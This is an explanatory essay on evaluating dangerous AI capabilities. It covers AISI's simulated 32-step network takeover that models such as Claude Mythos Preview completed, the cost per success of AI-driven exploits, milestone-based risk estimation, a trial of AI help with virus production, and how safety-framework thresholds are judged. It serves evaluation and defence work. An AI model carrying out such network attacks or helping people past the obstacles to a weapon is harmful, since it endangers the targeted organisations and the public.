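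Danger could also rise quickly while ability rises slowly. *AI Can Suddenly Become Dangerous Despite Gradual Progress* compares an AI system's chance of outwitting humanity to a chess player's chance of winning. Under the standard rating formula, a player's expected score rises from about 24% when rated 200 points below the opponent to about 76% when rated 200 points above. The essay adds that the necessary abilities may not all appear in the same model at once, which would give people a chance to study them separately.

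The other reply to the completion argument is that the model doesn't have to complete anything, because a person can supply the missing steps. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this using the metaphor of ladders and gates. A gate is the point where a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is what the actor can use to reach it, such as money, expertise, materials and equipment. A state or a well-equipped laboratory already has much of the ladder, and a model may add only the missing rungs.

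A model that can do 90% of the work may be no use to a novice but very useful to a laboratory that can do the other 10%. Even if a model completes every task, a novice may still lack the materials. The same score can therefore correspond to very different risks, whether or not it counts partial progress. CSIS recommends that evaluators specify the actor, the harm and the obstacle that the model removes.

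### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first completions, in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

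The average of 16 steps out of 32 was a warning of a kind, since a model that gets halfway through an attack clearly has some ability. But that average doesn't determine how often a model will finish. Every attempt could stop halfway, which gives no completions, or half the attempts could finish and the other half fail immediately, which gives a 50% completion rate.

A forecaster could apply the mirage paper's formula to the 32 steps instead of tokens. If all steps are equally hard and the first failure ends the attempt, an average of 16 steps implies a 95.3% chance of passing each step and a 22% chance of finishing. An average of 22 implies 97.6% per step and a 46% chance of finishing. Both predicted completion rates are higher than the observed 0% and 30%, though ten attempts per model are too few to reject the formula. The assumption of equal difficulty is doubtful, because one hard step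 can stop every attempt.

The averages are also less useful as a warning because they include completed attempts. Mythos Preview's ten attempts covered about 220 steps in total. The three that finished account for 96 of these, so the other seven averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6's average. About four fifths of the improvement in the average came from the attempts that finished. Judging whether partial progress predicts completion would require tracking the step counts of models that haven't yet finished over several generations.

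The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 could be due to chance, since two models that each finish 45% of the time would differ by at least three successes in about 26% of such comparisons. Ten attempts give a poor estimate of a success rate, but a single success is enough to prove that a model is able to finish.

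Step counts are better at showing where a model gets stuck. The April version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete AISI's second simulation, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office network, so AISI didn't conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, which a success rate of zero alone would have suggested. The newer version finished this attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

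Both scores also depend on how much computing the testers allow. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and found that performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computing used per attempt, with no plateau. Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. A model that fails at that limit might succeed with more tokens.

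Even a completed attack in these tests is a proxy for a real one. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and the model starts with access to the network and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but AISI can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

People disagree about whether these results were a surprise. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, a statement from an industry body, describes the cyber abilities of current models as part of a long-standing trend rather than an unexpected jump. AISI had estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models complete with 80% success was doubling every 4.7 months, so further improvement was predictable. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did substantially better than this trend predicted, and AISI says it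 is unclear whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend. AISI also says its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

### Attackers who can try again

A success rate of 0.1% can be as useful to an attacker as to a mathematician with a proof checker, because 1,000 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. This requires that the attacker can recognise a success and loses little when an attempt fails. Both conditions often hold for attacks on computers.

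Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, from a company that evaluates the cyber abilities of AI models, proposes a measure for such cases called expected cost per success. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Irregular gives two examples from its own tests:

| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
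| Moving through a network using a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

The model succeeds more than twice as often at the second challenge, but each success costs over four times as much on average. Irregular considers both challenges practically solved because many attackers can afford these costs. An unlucky attacker would pay more than the average. To have a 95% chance of at least one success on the first challenge, an attacker would need about 175 attempts, which would cost roughly $670.

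A model that scores zero in 100 attempts could still have a true success rate of almost 3% (at 95% confidence). At $3.81 per attempt, that rate would produce one success for about every $130 spent. Irregular therefore wants evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up, since a task that is unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2.

Whether attempts succeed independently matters less to an attacker who will accept any target. Suppose a model can always break into one in 1,000 networks and never into the rest. Retrying a network after a failure is pointless, but an attacker who tries 1,000 different networks will probably get into at least one. A company that wants a model to do its accounts gains nothing if the model can only do another company's.

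Retrying helps much less when failures have consequences. If each failed attempt has a 1% chance of exposing the attacker, and exposure ends the campaign, an attacker with a 0.1% success rate per attempt has only about a 9% chance of ever succeeding, however many attempts they plan. Irregular makes the same exception for a skilled group attacking one sensitive target, where a high success rate in very few attempts may matter more than cost.

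Rare outcomes can also become likely without a determined attacker. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) argues that reliable forecasts of how often safeguards will fail are crucial for models with millions of users. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a million requests, ten million requests will produce about ten harmful answers.

In a laboratory, each attempt takes longer and requires materials, but a skilled team can still work with a low success rate. CSIS describes researchers who used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 worked. This success rate of about 5% was enough for a team with the staff and equipment to test them all.

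### Estimates built from milestones

Measuring very rare successes directly can take thousands of attempts. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed using partial progress to estimate the success rate on the whole task with less testing. Testers divide the task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. They start the agent at each milestone as if it had already done the earlier work, measure how often it reaches the next one, and multiply the rates.

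If a model has a 10% chance of passing each of a task's four milestones, its estimated chance of completing the whole task is 1 in 10,000. Testing the whole task would take 10,000 attempts on average to see one success, while 100 attempts at each milestone would produce about ten successes per milestone.

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) checked the method on ten tasks that models could sometimes complete. They ran each task in full 100 times and made 100 attempts at each milestone. When they counted a full run as successful only if it passed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval for one task. The true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks when they counted any run with the right final answer, and the method consistently underestimated success.

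The agents had found other ways to do the task. The milestones described only one, so multiplying their success rates gave the chance of succeeding that way and underestimated the overall chance of success. An underestimate is the worse error in a danger test, because an attacker doesn't have to follow the evaluator's plan. This happened even though Højmark and colleagues had chosen highly sequential tasks, which should favour the method.

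Phuong and colleagues used a fallback method to estimate success rates for agents that couldn't pass the milestones. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, ranked by the probability the model assigns them, and an expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert picks the i-th proposal, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). This factor is 1/2 even when the expert picks the first proposal, so an agent that needs no help over ten steps would get an estimate of about 1 in 1,000. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were far too low and showed little correlation with the true rates.

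They recommended borrowing better methods from research on rare events. A later paper, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), covers the case in which the agent fails every attempt at every milestone. The paper calls this a clean sheet and examines how much it can guarantee about someone who keeps trying.

The answer depends on what a failure costs. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, success needs an unbroken run through all k milestones. If the agent keeps the progress it has made, it only needs k successes in total. When each milestone has a small chance p of success and the agent makes B attempts in all, the chance of finishing is approximately

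Bp^k if every failure sends it back to the start, and

(Bp)^k / k! if it keeps its progress.

With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to one of Phuong's tasks, which had four milestones. Two early Gemini models had failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. The goal is to guarantee, with 97.5% confidence, that the chance of finishing is at most 1%. If failures erase all progress, the record supports this for up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a more exact calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, it supports only 10. (An attempt here is one try at one milestone, not at the whole task.)

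Forty failures in a row can justify quite different statements about risk, depending, for example, on whether an intruder loses access after each mistake or keeps the access already gained.

Even these guarantees depend on the assumptions that there are no other routes and that the agent's chance at a milestone is never higher in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before. The second assumption fails if successes share a cause. Suppose an agent passes both milestones of a task if it knows a certain trick and neither if it doesn't, and it has a 10% chance of knowing the trick. It finishes the task 10% of the time, but multiplying its pass rates for the two milestones gives 1%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't check these assumptions.

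AISI's 32-step test avoids the multiplication by running the attack from start to finish. This has become practical because recent models complete the attack often enough for ten attempts to be informative.

### A laboratory trial with nine completions

In biology, the important question is often whether a model helps people succeed, which requires comparing them with people who don't have one. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together represent producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, and the other also had leading language models with their safety filters off.

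The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The models may still have helped. The model group's completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models that cut completion to about a quarter or more than doubled it. If two more people in the model group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18.

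The trial had low statistical power because completions were rare. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, or about 45 completions in total, but they observed only nine. At the success rate they observed in the internet group, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time.

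Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate still uses pass/fail results, but it is more precise because it uses more of them. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and the researchers planned this analysis only after the trial. The result does suggest that a very large effect on a typical task, such as a fivefold increase, is unlikely for these models and novices.

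In a separate analysis that measured partial progress, Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each participant got. The group with access to models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. The probability that the models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

The result of 21 out of 22 steps is less impressive than it looks, because the steps aren't independent. Someone who never starts a task also misses all its later steps, so a group that starts more often tends to stay ahead. The model group was behind only in completing the DNA assembly task, where the models often gave wrong information. On that task, people with models asked for materials sooner but asked for the correct ones about as often as the other group.

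The step counts therefore suggest that the models helped novices get started and get further, but they can't show that the extra progress would have led to more completions. Hong and colleagues think it might have, given more time, since people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish. A longer trial could test this by following people who were still partway through at eight weeks.

Written plans are even weaker evidence of practical ability. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for one kind of laboratory work with viruses. The trial found no such gain when people had to do the hands-on work.

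Completing the trial's tasks also isn't the same as making a weapon, because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of completing one project from start to finish. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

### From mixed evidence to a yes or no

Developers of advanced models publish safety frameworks, which name capabilities that a model must not reach without stronger safeguards. The evidence on whether a model has reached one may combine success rates, step counts and expert opinions, but the framework requires a yes-or-no finding. People choose the threshold for that finding and usually describe it in words.

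*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's thresholds. A model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if its help would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon and goes materially beyond what other public tools and research offer. It reaches the threshold for cyber attacks if its help would enable a moderately skilled person to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.

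Both definitions describe finished work, so a graded score can't directly show whether a model meets them. They also compare the model with what people could already do, which requires a control group or an estimate of one. "Reliably" needs a numerical threshold. A 5% completion rate is hardly reliable for one novice, but if 100 novices tried independently, about five would succeed. The quoted definition doesn't specify how many people might try.

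The trial by Hong and colleagues gives no reason to say that mid-2025 models had crossed this weapons threshold. Few people finished, and those with models did no better than those without. But the trial didn't test experts or a complete project, and it was too small to exclude a doubling of the success rate.

AISI's results are harder to classify. Mythos Preview finished a long attack without help, which goes beyond assisting a moderately skilled person. But the company's definition requires new, high-value vulnerabilities, and an attack on a simulated network without defenders doesn't show that the model can find them in well-protected software. One evaluator could treat the attack as strong evidence that the model has crossed the threshold, while another could say that the required ability hasn't been tested.

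The finding depends on whether a company requires proof that a model has a dangerous ability or proof that it is safe. If a model fails a dangerous task ten times out of ten, a company that needs proof of the ability before it acts will find that the model hasn't reached the threshold. But the ten failures only show, with 95% confidence, that the model's success rate is below about 26%. A company that needs proof of safety would have to treat the same model as if it had crossed the threshold, or run more attempts. Partial progress can help it choose, because ten failures at the first step of the task are more reassuring than ten failures at the last step.
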